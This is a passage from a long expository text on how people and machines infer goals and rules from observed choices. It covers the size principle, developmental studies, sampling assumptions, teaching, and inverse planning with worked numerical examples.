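| 3 | 100% | 78.4% | 36.9% |

In the table, the run from the half-and-half box is less than four times as probable with a difference of 3 as with a difference of 1, while the run from the box with few discs is about 46 times as probable. So a run of rare toys is evidence that a preference exists and that it is strong. A sensible observer might be less than 97% sure after the half-and-half box partly because a mild preference for discs explains that run fairly well, much as "fruit, preferably apples" explained the apples in the shop.

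The model fits the children's choices closely. The mean squared error was 0.008 in Lucas and colleagues' 2014 paper, and the correlation in the earlier version was 0.93. The model's only adjustable number is the spread of the bell curve, whose value hardly affected the fit. But there were only three boxes and three toys to choose from, so a high correlation is fairly easy to get.

The one visible mismatch between the model and the children concerns the box that held only discs. The model treats choices from that box as uninformative, but the children chose the disc somewhat more often than the other toys. The difference from chance was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children realised Squirrel could have taken nothing. When they added one unseen alternative to each choice, the correlation rose to 0.95. If they are right, the tendency should disappear when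 children know that Squirrel has to take something. The strength of the evidence from any choice depends on what the person could have done instead, and an observer may not see all the alternatives.

Lucas and colleagues also report a then-unpublished experiment by Hu and others, whose results a model with only yes-or-no goals could not explain. A puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten, but never had to choose between A and B. Of 31 preschoolers, 86% inferred that the puppet would prefer A, even though it had picked B more often in total. They seem to have judged how strongly the puppet liked each toy from how consistently it chose that toy.

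### Whose preference is it?

A child who watches someone choose also has to decide how many people share the preference. Very young children seem to assume at first that everyone does. In a 1997 experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand and asked for some food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the offers from 14-month-olds and 69% of those from 18-month-olds.

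Lucas and colleagues argue that the younger children's mistake could be rational. An infant has mostly seen the choices of close family, whose tastes resemble the infant's own. The theory that everybody likes the same things explains a few such choices well, and it is simpler than the theory that each person has their own tastes. The evidence that tastes differ becomes convincing only after the infant has seen many choices.

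Ma and Xu (2011) tested whether a run of unlikely choices could change a child's mind about what someone else likes. According to *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information to predict others' actions* (Kayhan, Heil and colleagues, 2019), two-year-olds began by assuming that the experimenter shared their own favourite. They gave up this assumption only when the experimenter repeatedly chose something else and the choices looked non-random.

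Ma and Xu found weaker signs of the same inference in 16-month-olds, who watched an actor choose a boring toy six times. Lucas and colleagues report that these infants later offered the actor a boring toy 44% of the time if exciting toys had outnumbered boring ones, and 9% of the time if there had been only boring toys.

In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues (2015) asked when preschoolers extend a preference to other individuals. One or two demonstrators chose objects that made up 18%, 50% or 100% of those available. Children treated a single demonstrator's choices as a purely personal preference. When two demonstrators made the same choice, children expected others of the same kind to share the preference. They extended it to an agent of a different kind only when both demonstrators had chosen the rare object.

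In this study, stronger evidence led to a broader conclusion. That is compatible with Bayesian reasoning. If two people independently pick the same rare object, it would be a coincidence if their tastes had nothing in common, so others may like it too, perhaps because it is good. The same choices can therefore support a narrow conclusion about what people like and a broad one about who likes it. A preference for narrow hypotheses needs to specify which of these it applies to.

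### How broad is the want?

These studies mainly test whether a preference exists, how strong it is, or who shares it. They give much less information about how broadly children interpret it. A child would choose the red disc whether they thought Squirrel liked red things, round things, or only discs of exactly that kind. To separate these hypotheses, the experimenter would have to offer something like a blue disc and a red cup.

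The number of examples also stayed fixed: Kushnir's puppet always took five toys, and Ma and Xu's actor made six choices in both conditions that Lucas and colleagues compare. Changing the contents of the box tests the ratio in the formula but not the exponent, which is the number of examples. So neither comparison shows whether children infer a narrower want as matching examples accumulate.

Lucas and colleagues' model could handle broader preferences, because it can assign utility to features as well as to whole objects. They predicted that a child who sees someone choose a variety of red objects will infer that the person likes red things, but in 2014 they listed this prediction as still to be tested.

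Fawcett and Markson (2010), whose results Lucas and colleagues model, came closer to measuring breadth. Two-year-olds watched two actors with opposite tastes, one of whom tended to like the same objects as the child. Each actor then looked at a hidden object and called it a favourite. The children chose the like-minded actor's favourite when it was another toy or came from a related category, such as books. They showed no consistent choice when the new category was remote, as food is from television programmes. Young children therefore seem to limit how far a shared taste extends, but the experiment doesn't show whether more examples would tighten the limit.

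*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes five experiments with 117 infants. Three-month-olds did not expect a reach to be for an object rather than a place. They quickly learned that a person wanted an object after seeing that person reach for it in different places, and that a person wanted a place after seeing reaches to it whatever was there. This is good evidence that infants compare specific goals. But the size principle isn't needed to explain the result, because reaching for the same object in a new place contradicts the hypothesis that the person wants the old place, so a learner who only eliminates goals that don't fit would reach the same answer.

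Baker and colleagues have modelled how people infer goals from whole sequences of actions, but in their models the observer also has to reason about how a person plans.

### Rules that forbid acts

Learning a rule is a related problem, because it means learning what other people don't want you to do. Many moral rules forbid people to cause an outcome but permit them to let it happen. Psychologists have attributed this distinction to emotion or to an innate moral grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) propose instead that children infer it from examples by the size principle.

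May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the argument with the rule about keeping promises. A child could take it narrowly, as a ban on breaking their own promises, or broadly, as a duty to minimise promise-breaking by anyone. Every promise the child breaks violates the rule on either reading. If the broad reading were right, we would expect adults to sometimes also tell the child off for letting a friend break a promise. Recorded conversations suggest that adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. Many such examples would be a suspicious coincidence under the broad rule, so the child has reason to adopt the narrow one.

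The experiments gave people examples of violations and then asked about new cases. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, describes the main finding. When the examples showed someone's action causing an outcome, people extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes, but not to someone who had failed to prevent the outcome.

It is less clear that the size principle produced this pattern. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) note that people inferred a rule about acts from a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. Under the size principle, one example multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow rule by the size ratio only once. If the broad rule covers three times as many possible violations as the narrow one, a learner who starts with even odds would be only 75% sure of the narrow rule after one example.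 If people are much surer than that, they probably expected a narrow rule from the start.

Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation comes from experience. Most of the rules that people learn are about acts, so they form an "overhypothesis", a general belief about what rules tend to be like, and use it as a Bayesian prior when learning the next rule. Quick learning from one example suggests that people's conclusions didn't depend mainly on the likelihood, but it can't show whether the expectation was learned or innate, because an innate bias would also act as a prior.

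Another problem with treating adults' complaints as a random sample of violations is that a child who hits someone is easier to notice than one who stands by. Adults may therefore complain mostly about acts even when the rule also covers failures to help, so their silence would be weak evidence that such failures are acceptable. The size of the broad rule is also hard to determine, because a person might have done many things to prevent any given harm, and there is no obvious way to count them.

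May accepts that the size principle can explain some narrow rules, but points out that broad ones are common. People often wrong one another through unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. May grants that children could learn such rules if they saw the right examples, but wants the theory to explain them fully. May also argues that adults change their moral views in other ways, such as by noticing an inconsistency. Many heterosexual Americans became more accepting of gay people because someone they already loved came out, which looks quite different from inferring a rule from a sample of violations.

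Favouring the narrow hypothesis is permissive rather than careful when the assistant is inferring a prohibition, because a narrow prohibition leaves more actions open, whereas a narrow want only leaves fewer outcomes to bring about. This matters more if people treat whatever no rule forbids as permitted, a principle of liberty that Nichols, in *Rational Rules*, tries to explain as something people learn.

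### Hibbles and Glerks

The most direct test of breadth varies the size of the group to which a rule might apply. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, told 480 adults about an island whose roughly 100 inhabitants belonged to two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. The adults watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, were each said to be breaking the rule. They then judged whether a member of the other group would also break the rule by wearing a ribbon.

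If the rule covered everyone, four violations from a small minority would be a suspicious coincidence, but four from a large majority would not. So the researchers varied the share of the population that belonged to the group in the video. They also tested 120 children aged five to eight, using shares of 20% and 80%. The figures below show how often people applied the rule to the other group, alongside the predictions of a Bayesian model that starts by treating the narrow and broad rules as equally likely. The 100% condition had only one group, so the question was about another member of it.

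| Share of population in the group shown | Model | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested |

Adults and children aged seven and eight adjusted the breadth of the rule in the predicted direction, but five- and six-year-olds mostly applied it to everybody, whatever the size of the group. The younger children did show some sensitivity to group size when the researchers asked them to state the rule in their own words.

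Everyone inferred broader rules than the model did. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior in favour of rules that apply to everyone. People would need some such prior to infer broad rules from this kind of evidence, because the size principle alone always favours the smallest group that fits.

A prior can't explain all of the gap, however, because it would multiply the odds on the broad rule by the same amount in every condition. The narrow rule covers four times as many people in the 80% condition as in the 20% condition. After four examples, the odds on the broad rule should therefore be 4^4 = 256 times as high in the 80% condition as in the 20% condition, whatever the prior. If we treat the adults' percentages as one person's beliefs, the odds were only about 2.4 times as high. Even a single example should have made them 4 times as high. On average, then, adults responded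 to group size far less than the formula requires, though the average might combine some people who followed the size principle closely with others who thought the choice of examples was no evidence of the rule's breadth.

These results may not carry over to wants. Partington and colleagues point out that children readily extend rules and conventions from one person to another but treat preferences as particular to the individual. Earlier studies of preferences found that children as young as three and a half used sampling information, whereas the youngest children here ignored it in their judgements. In a comparable test for wants, participants would see someone choose apples from shelves with different proportions of apples, pears and other goods. The test would vary the number of apples taken, and participants would then be asked whether the person would be happy with a pear.

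## How much does the inference depend on where the behaviour came from?

Three apples in a basket favour "apples" over "fruit" by 64 to 1 if the customer picked them at random from everything she would be happy with. If the assistant picked them out and she only nodded, they don't favour "apples" at all. Most real behaviour falls between these cases, so anyone who infers goals from it has to judge how much each observation should count. To study how people make this judgement, psychologists have given them identical examples and changed only how the examples came about.

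### The same examples from a teacher or a learner

In a second paper from 2007, *Sensitivity to sampling in Bayesian word learning*, Xu and Tenenbaum gave people three objects of one narrow kind, all with the same new name. For some participants, a teacher who knew the word chose the objects. Others saw one named object, picked two more themselves, and heard that they had guessed right. The size principle applies only to the teacher's examples, because only someone who knows the word can deliberately choose from the set of objects it names. Adults and children extended the word more narrowly when the teacher had chosen the objects.

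The study had only 14 adults and 24 children, which leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. For adults it was 1.49 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 2.97. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), Lewis and Frank reported five replications, four online and one in person. All five effects were in the predicted direction but much smaller, from 0.17 to 0.71, and only the last two were statistically significant. The fifth replication had 500 participants, a number fixed in advance, and found the largest effect. Pooling all seven results gives 0.53, about a third of the original estimate.

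Lewis and Frank could have biased their replications by dropping learners who picked objects outside the narrow kind (63 of them in the fifth experiment), since no one in the teacher condition could be dropped for that reason. But those learners probably had broader ideas of the word to begin with, so dropping them more likely hid some of the effect than created it.

### Squeaky balls

Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, found a similar sensitivity in infants about 15 months old. An adult took blue balls from a box of blue and yellow ones and squeezed each to make it squeak. She then gave the infant a yellow ball, which didn't squeak, and the researchers recorded whether the infant squeezed it.

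| How the blue balls came out of the box | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|
| Three taken from a mostly blue box | 80% |
| One taken from a mostly yellow box | 82% |
| Two taken from a mostly yellow box | 47% |
| Three taken from a mostly yellow box | 33% and 38% (two groups) |
| Three shaken out of a mostly yellow box | 76% |

The mostly yellow box held 16 balls, 4 of them blue. If the adult was choosing balls that squeak, each blue ball favours "only blue balls squeak" over "all balls squeak" by 16 to 4, a factor of 4. Three blue balls favour it by 64 to 1, the same as three examples in the shop. When the adult instead shook the box upside down and three blue balls fell out, she plainly wasn't choosing them, and most infants went back to expecting the yellow ball to squeak.

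This experiment also varied the number of examples, which the studies of children's inferences about preferences kept fixed. Infants generalised less as the number rose from one to three. Seeing more squeezing doesn't explain this, because infants who saw a single blue ball squeezed six times still squeezed the yellow one 82% of the time. However, each group had only about 15 to 17 infants, and they were learning about balls, not about what the adult wanted.

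The infants weren't told whether the adult reaching into the box was choosing squeaky balls (strong sampling) or grabbing at random (weak sampling). Gweon and colleagues' model can handle this by inferring the sampling process as well. If both processes seem equally likely at first, three blue balls still favour "only blue balls squeak" by about 32 to 1. Certainty about strong sampling would give 64 to 1, and halving so large a ratio matters little. This version of the model fitted the infants' behaviour about as well as one that assumes strong sampling, so the results don't show which the infants were using. They do count against a fixed assumption of weak sampling, which would have produced the same behaviour in every row of the table.

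### What a lesson adds

Good teachers choose the true examples that best convey the point, so what they leave out is also informative. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested whether preschoolers take this into account. Their toy could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed mirror image, but the experimenter demonstrated only the squeak and then left the child to play.

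In a study of 85 children, those who were told "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and then shown its squeak discovered an average of 0.72 of its three other functions. The average was 1.15 for children who saw no demonstration, 1.2 for those who saw the experimenter set off the squeak apparently by accident, and 1.3 for those who got the full lesson but then saw the experimenter break off to attend to something else. This last group had experienced the same friendly, instructive manner as the first, so manner alone doesn't explain the difference. But because the experimenter broke off, these children had no reason to think that the lesson was finished.

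A second experiment, with 64 children, included an adult who said to herself "I like to make my toy squeak" and did so twice. Children who saw this found an average of 1.00 other functions, compared with 0.50 after a direct lesson. Children who overheard the lesson being given to another child also found few (0.75), but those who overheard it being given to an adult found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children expect a teacher to tailor the lesson to what the pupil already knows, and think other children know about as much as they do.

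The adult who liked squeaking was acting on a preference, so the children could learn little from her action about what else the toy could do, though they may still have learned a good deal about what she liked. Whether an action counts as a strong sample depends on the question the observer is trying to answer.

The model behind these experiments can be used to calculate how much more a lesson should count. Suppose a teacher can show a pupil one item from the shop, and the pupil starts out thinking "apples" and "fruit" equally likely. A pupil who assumes ordinary strong sampling would be 80% sure of "apples" after seeing an apple and certain of "fruit" after seeing a pear. Now suppose the teacher chooses each item with a probability proportional to how strongly it would make this pupil believe the right answer. A teacher with "apples" in mind always shows an apple, while a teacher with "fruit"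 in mind shows one only once in 16 times, instead of the one time in four that random choice would give. If the pupil knows that the teacher reasons like this, a single apple favours "apples" by 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which is as much evidence as two apples from a customer would give.

### Selection without a teacher

Teaching and strong sampling are easy to confuse because both lead to narrower conclusions. Hayes, Banner and Navarro (2017), in *Sampling frames, Bayesian inference and inductive reasoning*, note that many studies had confused them, leaving open whether people narrow their conclusions only when somebody is trying to help them. Their example, in which nobody is teaching, is a person who wants to know which plants make them sneeze. If they test only sunflowers, they learn nothing about whether daisies make them sneeze. If they instead look through a list of plants that gave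 a positive allergy test and find only sunflowers, the absence of daisies is evidence that daisies don't.

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, tested this by showing 225 people the same 12 small rocks from an imaginary planet, all of which contained a substance called plaxium. One group learned that the robot collecting the rocks had a claw too small for large ones. The other learned that a camera sensitive to plaxium had picked out the rocks. After two rocks, the groups gave similar answers about whether large rocks would contain plaxium. After six rocks, and again after twelve, the camera group was clearly less willing to expect it.

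This is some of the best evidence that adults narrow their conclusions with more examples when the selection process justifies it, and it doesn't depend on a helpful speaker. A further experiment with 789 people found a limit to this by varying how common large rocks were on the planet. If large rocks are rare, their absence from the sample should mean less to the camera group, but this matters less for the claw group, which had no reason to expect them anyway. People did expect plaxium in large rocks somewhat more when such rocks were rare, but there was no clear sign that the camera group adjusted more than the claw group. An observer with this limitation might see that a customer never buys mangoes and conclude that she dislikes them, without allowing for how seldom the shop has any.

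### Trusting the examples only partly

An observer often can't tell whether a choice came from within the true set. Navarro and colleagues proposed a likelihood for this situation. Each observation is strongly sampled with probability θ, and otherwise comes from anywhere in the set X of all possible items:

P(x | h) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h| if x belongs to h, and 0 otherwise

Setting θ to 1 gives the size principle, and setting it to 0 gives weak sampling. In the shop, |X| is 100. With θ = 0.1, the probability of a particular apple is 0.009 + 0.02 = 0.029 under "apples" and 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014 under "fruit". Each apple therefore favours "apples" by a factor of about 2.07, compared with 4 under the size principle. Three apples give a factor of about 8.9 instead of 64, so "fruit", which started ten times as plausible, stays just ahead.

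| θ | Ratio per apple | Ratio after three apples | Posterior of "fruit" after three | "Apples" takes the lead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90.9% | never |
| 0.01 | 1.14 | 1.5 | 87.0% | 18th apple |
| 0.1 | 2.07 | 8.9 | 52.9% | 4th apple |
| 0.2 | 2.67 | 19.0 | 34.5% | 3rd apple |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 42.9 | 18.9% | 2nd apple |
| 1 | 4 | 64 | 13.5% | 2nd apple |

Any θ above zero eventually leads to the narrow goal if the observer keeps seeing apples. Navarro and colleagues make the same point about large samples in general, where every version except pure weak sampling leads to the same inference. A low θ therefore only delays the conclusion, and an observer who is wrong to give any weight to strong sampling will still become confident of the narrow goal.

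A surprising amount of the preference for "apples" also survives when θ is as low as 0.1, because a particular apple has only a 1 in 100 chance of coming from the uninformative part of the mixture, but a 1 in 5 chance of coming from a customer who wants apples. Under "apples", each apple is therefore more likely than not to have been a genuine choice, even though only a tenth of all observations are. The result therefore depends on how many other things the shop sells. If it stocked 1,000 items instead of 100, the ratio per apple with the same θ would be about 3.5. Navarro and colleagues also describe θ more loosely, as the share of the observations that count as genuine samples. On that reading, three apples with θ = 0.1 count as 0.3 of an apple and favour "apples" by only about 1.5 to 1. Anyone who builds such a discount into a system has to choose between these two meanings of θ.

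Navarro and colleagues fitted θ to individual people. In their first experiment, 22 students saw a few temperatures at which a bacterium survives, or similar facts about soil and foraging animals, and judged how likely the fact was to hold at other values. Adding examples made people less willing to generalise beyond them, but only by 2.3 percentage points on average, and by 3.0 in a second experiment with 20 people. Individuals varied widely. Most people's fitted θ fell between 0 and 1, usually towards the low end, but some people's was 0 and others' was 1. Two people could agree after three examples and then disagree after seeing more, because they interpreted the examples differently.

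The second experiment also varied the cover story. Some participants read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit, and others that they had gathered it more or less at random, but this made no detectable difference to θ. Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2013), in *The role of sampling assumptions in generalization with multiple categories*, suspected the story was too subtle. They told some of their 318 online participants that scientists had picked out temperatures at which bacteria were alive, and others that an automated process had tested various temperatures. With this clearer contrast, people generalised more narrowly from the scientists' examples. Going from three examples to six had little effect in that experiment's single-category task, and generalisation clearly tightened only in a follow-up with many more examples.

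So people respond to the source of examples when it is obvious, but their default assumptions vary too much for a machine to copy a standard value of θ from them, and the value has to come from knowledge of the situation.

### Habits and repeats

Part of that knowledge is whether the observations are independent. Navarro and colleagues give the example of someone who is learning how strong beer is and tries Victoria Bitter twice, then another Australian lager, then an Australian pale ale. All four drinks contain about 4.6% alcohol. A learner who treated them as four independent draws from all the world's beers would be too sure that beer is always about that strong, and would be surprised by a Belgian ale at 8.5%. The second Victoria Bitter added no information, and the other beers came from the same country and probably the same sort of bar.

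Much of what people do is repetition of this kind. Suppose that on each visit the customer repeats her last choice out of habit with probability 0.8, and otherwise picks at random from everything she likes. Her first apple favours "apples" by 4 to 1, as before. The probability that she then buys the same kind again is 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84 under "apples" and 0.8 + 0.2/20 = 0.81 under "fruit", so the second purchase favours "apples" by only 1.04 to 1. Three identical purchases together favour "apples" by about 4.3 to 1 instead of 64 to 1, and "fruit" still leads overall by 2.3 to 1.

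If she takes a different kind of apple each time, habit can't explain the purchases, and each one counts for the full factor of 4. A Bramley, a Cox and a Gala are therefore much better evidence for "apples" than three Bramleys. Observations also count for less when a single decision produces several of them, as when a recipe calls for three apples. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of separate decisions, which can be far smaller than the number of recorded actions.

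### Showing and doing

Someone who demonstrates a task for a robot may perform it as usual or change it to make the goal clearer. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) illustrates the difference with three blocks. The green and red blocks are side by side, and the blue one is further away. The teacher wants to show "blue next to green". Moving the blue block to the other two would leave it near both, so the goal could also be "blue next to red". Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear because the red block is left behind.

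*Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 paper by Mark Ho and colleagues, found that people asked to teach a task by demonstration behaved differently from people simply doing it, in ways that a Bayesian model of teaching predicted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which does not account for teaching, also learned better from the teaching demonstrations than from the ordinary behaviour.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained simulated robots, a teacher and a learner, to arrange blocks in 35 different ways. During training, the teacher earned an extra reward whenever it could infer its goal from its own movements, which pushed it towards unambiguous demonstrations. The learner earned a similar reward. Together, these rewards reduced ambiguity and made learning faster, especially when there were few demonstrations. However, the learner received feedback from the teaching program on whether each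 guess was right, and it kept only the demonstrations it had understood. A household robot will often get no such feedback.

A robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching can become too confident in a narrow hypothesis. A customer who likes any fruit and picks at random takes an apple one time in four. When she does, a robot that began with even odds on "apples" and "any fruit", and assumes she is simply shopping, becomes 80% sure of "apples". That is wrong but leaves room for doubt. If the robot thinks she is teaching it, it becomes 94% sure.

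Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan analysed this mistake in a 2019 paper, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* They considered a person and a robot who share the same payoff. The person is either literal, meaning that they just do the task, or pedagogic, meaning that they choose actions to inform a robot that reads behaviour literally. The robot either reads behaviour literally or reads it as a lesson. The four combinations then have a fixed order, from best to worst:

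1. a pedagogic person with a robot that expects lessons
2. a pedagogic person with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a robot that expects lessons

The proof has three steps. A robot that expects lessons is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so this pair does at least as well as a pedagogic person with a robot that reads behaviour literally. A pedagogic person is the best partner for a literal robot, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a literal robot. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a robot that expects lessons. A literal robot therefore avoids the worst outcome whichever kind of person it meets. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data supported this conclusion.

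The ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are. If nearly everyone who uses a robot is deliberately teaching it, a robot that expects to be taught could still do better on average. But when it is unclear whether people are teaching, the result favours reading their behaviour literally, which means a weaker preference for narrow goals.

### What else was on offer

The number of options also limits how much one choice can reveal. Suppose there are k options and all of them serve the broad goal equally well, so that a person with that goal would choose each with probability 1/k. The narrow goal can at most make the observed choice certain, so one choice can favour the narrow goal by at most k to 1. The same limit holds for any broad goal that the chosen option serves at least as well as the others do, provided that people are never less likely to choose a better option than a worse one. If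 another option serves the broad goal better, the ratio can exceed k, but then the choice counts against that goal because it predicts a different choice, not because it is broad.

When the customer has two options, each choice can favour "apples" over "fruit" by at most 2 to 1. If the options are an apple and a pear, "apples" predicts the apple for certain and "fruit" gives it an even chance. Three such choices favour "apples" by at most 8 to 1, so "fruit" would still lead after three and lose its lead at the fourth. A choice between an apple and a bottle of bleach provides no evidence, because both goals predict the apple. A pair can distinguish the goals only if one option satisfies both and the other satisfies only the broad one.

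Mistakes lower the limit further. If a person who wants apples picks the wrong item one time in ten, choosing the apple over the pear favours "apples" by 1.8 to 1, while choosing the pear counts against it by 5 to 1. Choosing a pear once therefore outweighs choosing an apple twice, which gives some protection against inferring too narrow a goal, as long as the person sometimes gets to choose a pear.

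Developers of language models often learn what people want from comparisons like these. A person marks the better of two answers to the same request, and the developers fit a reward function to many such marks. Each mark can favour a narrow account of what people want by no more than about 2 to 1, however rare the preferred kind of answer is. A demonstration can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a person writes an answer that satisfies a narrow goal, and only one in a thousand of the answers that satisfy the broad goal also satisfies the narrow one. Under strong sampling, that answer favours the narrow goal by 1,000 to 1, and matching it would take at least ten well-chosen comparisons. A ranking of four answers can favour the narrow goal by at most 24 to 1, because there are 24 possible orders.

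The source of the options also matters. The person comparing two answers usually did not write them. If the model that wrote them is always polite, the preferred and rejected answers will all be polite, so the comparisons contain no evidence about whether the person cares about politeness. A learner that looked only at the preferred answers and treated them as strong samples of what the person wants would mistake their shared politeness for a suspicious coincidence, when it only reflects how the model writes.

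In their 2020 paper *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan examined what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. They found that some of these errors do no harm on average, while others lead the robot to believe the opposite of what it should. For example, suppose a customer in the shop prefers pears but takes an apple because the pears have sold out. An assistant who thinks there were pears on the shelf concludes that the customer prefers apples.

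Activity logs, such as purchase histories and viewing records, make this error likely because they usually record what people chose but not what else they could have chosen. They also cover only part of a person's life. If a customer buys her pears at the market, her loyalty card from another shop will show none. As with the robot's small claw, the absence of pears is no evidence about her tastes.

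A system that acts on its inferences can make the problem worse by changing the options people choose from. Suppose a shopping app infers from three purchases that a customer wants apples, and from then on shows her only apples. She likes fruit in general, so she keeps buying them. These later purchases should leave the odds between "apples" and "fruit" unchanged. But if the app treats them as free choices from the whole shop, each one multiplies the odds on "apples" by 4, and five of them multiply the odds by over a thousand.

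## Why does inverse planning favour narrow goals without being told to?

People who want something usually plan. A customer who wants an apple considers where the apples are, how long it will take to reach them and whether something nearer would do. The size principle leaves this planning out and treats each thing a person does as a random draw from the outcomes that would satisfy them. Inverse planning includes it, inferring goals by estimating how likely a roughly rational planner with each possible goal would be to act as the person did. The preference for narrow goals follows from how this method distributes probability, so nobody has to add a rule for it.

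### From a goal to a probability for each action

The observer starts by supposing that the person has a certain goal. For each action the person could take now, the observer works out what it would cost to reach the goal by starting that way. Cost can mean distance, time or effort. The observer then turns these costs into probabilities, on the assumption that people usually take the cheapest route but not always:

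P(action | goal) = exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal after that action) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all available actions)

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best action. If β is 0, every action is equally likely, so behaviour carries no information about goals. If β is large, the person hardly ever takes a detour.

Suppose a woman at a junction is heading for either the library or the station. She would reach the library in 4 minutes by turning left or 6 by turning right, and the times are reversed for the station. With β = 1, she turns left 88% of the time if she wants the library and 12% of the time if she wants the station, so a left turn favours the library by about 7.4 to 1. With β = 2, it would favour the library by about 55 to 1. The observer repeats this for each later action, multiplies the ratios, and uses Bayes' rule to combine the product with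 the prior.

### Aliens in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's judgements match this calculation. Sixteen people watched a dot, described as an alien, move across a grid towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. A wall stood in the way, and in some displays it had a gap. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was.

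The gap changed what people inferred from the same path. When the wall was solid, an alien heading for either A or B had to go round it, so people thought the two goals were about equally likely. When there was a gap and the alien went round anyway, people thought B was less likely, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

The researchers compared people's ratings with three versions of inverse planning and a rule of thumb. In a second experiment, people saw the whole path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point. In a third, they saw up to four paths to the same place and predicted the alien's route from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's answers.

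| What the model assumes | Judging as the alien moves | Judging in hindsight | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the last move headed for | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule did almost as well as the best planning model in the first experiment, because both favoured the same goal in most displays. The displays that best separated them had a gap in the wall and a latest move that suited A and B equally. When the alien had gone round the wall, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as inverse planning predicts, whereas the last-move rule predicts about equal ratings.

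No version of inverse planning matched people's judgments best in all three experiments, but in each one, the version that did was also the one that best explained the aliens' movements. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer what kind of goal an alien has as well as which goal it is. The evidence comes from 55 people in total and simple mazes where the shortest route is easy to see.

### Why broad goals lose probability

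The preference for narrow goals is easiest to see in the maximum-entropy model, which gives a probability to a whole course of behaviour at once instead of to each action. With ξ for a course of behaviour and R for a reward function:

P(ξ | R) = exp(R(ξ)) ÷ Z(R)

Here Z(R), the partition function, is the sum of exp(R) over every possible course of behaviour. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the economists' formula for children's choices of toys, with courses of behaviour in place of toys.

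Suppose two reward functions give the observed behaviour the same reward. The numerator is then the same for both, so the ratio of their Zs determines how strongly the behaviour favours one over the other. A reward function that also rewards many other behaviours has a larger Z and so makes the observed behaviour less probable, which is an instance of the Bayesian Occam's razor.

The shop example shows how this relates to the size principle. Suppose an item that satisfies the customer earns a reward of r and every other item earns 0. With 5 kinds of apple and 20 kinds of fruit among 100 items, Z is 5e^r + 95 if the goal is "apples" and 20e^r + 80 if it is "fruit".

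| Reward r for a satisfying item | Evidence for "apples" from one apple | From three apples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.24 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.46 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 5 | 3.64 to 1 | 48 to 1 |
| 10 | 4.00 to 1 | 64 to 1 |

Inverse planning therefore reduces to the size principle when the customer practically never takes something she doesn't want. As her choices become less reliable, the preference for the narrow goal weakens, and it disappears when she chooses at random. Adding the same amount to every reward has no effect, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

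Baker's planner has a similar sum in its denominator, but for each action separately. If three of the four streets at a crossroads lead to equally near cafés, someone who wants any café takes each of those streets about a third of the time, while someone who wants the café on one particular street nearly always takes that street.

### How often would random action succeed?

Most real tasks allow too many courses of behaviour to add up one by one. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) avoids this sum for specifications, which are yes-or-no rules for whether a course of behaviour does the task correctly. Its formula needs only two numbers: how often the demonstrator succeeds, and how often someone acting at random would succeed.

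The maximum-entropy model distinguishes between successful behaviours only by how readily the environment produces them. It therefore starts with a demonstration's probability under random action and scales it up or down. If the demonstration satisfies the specification, the model multiplies that probability by the demonstrator's success rate divided by the success rate of random action. If it doesn't, the multiplier is the demonstrator's failure rate divided by the failure rate of random action.

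Suppose the demonstrator succeeds 95% of the time, while random action would achieve a broad goal 50% of the time and a narrow one 5% of the time.

| Demonstration | Multiplier under the broad goal | Multiplier under the narrow goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits both goals | 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 | 0.95/0.05 = 19 | favours narrow by 10 to 1 |
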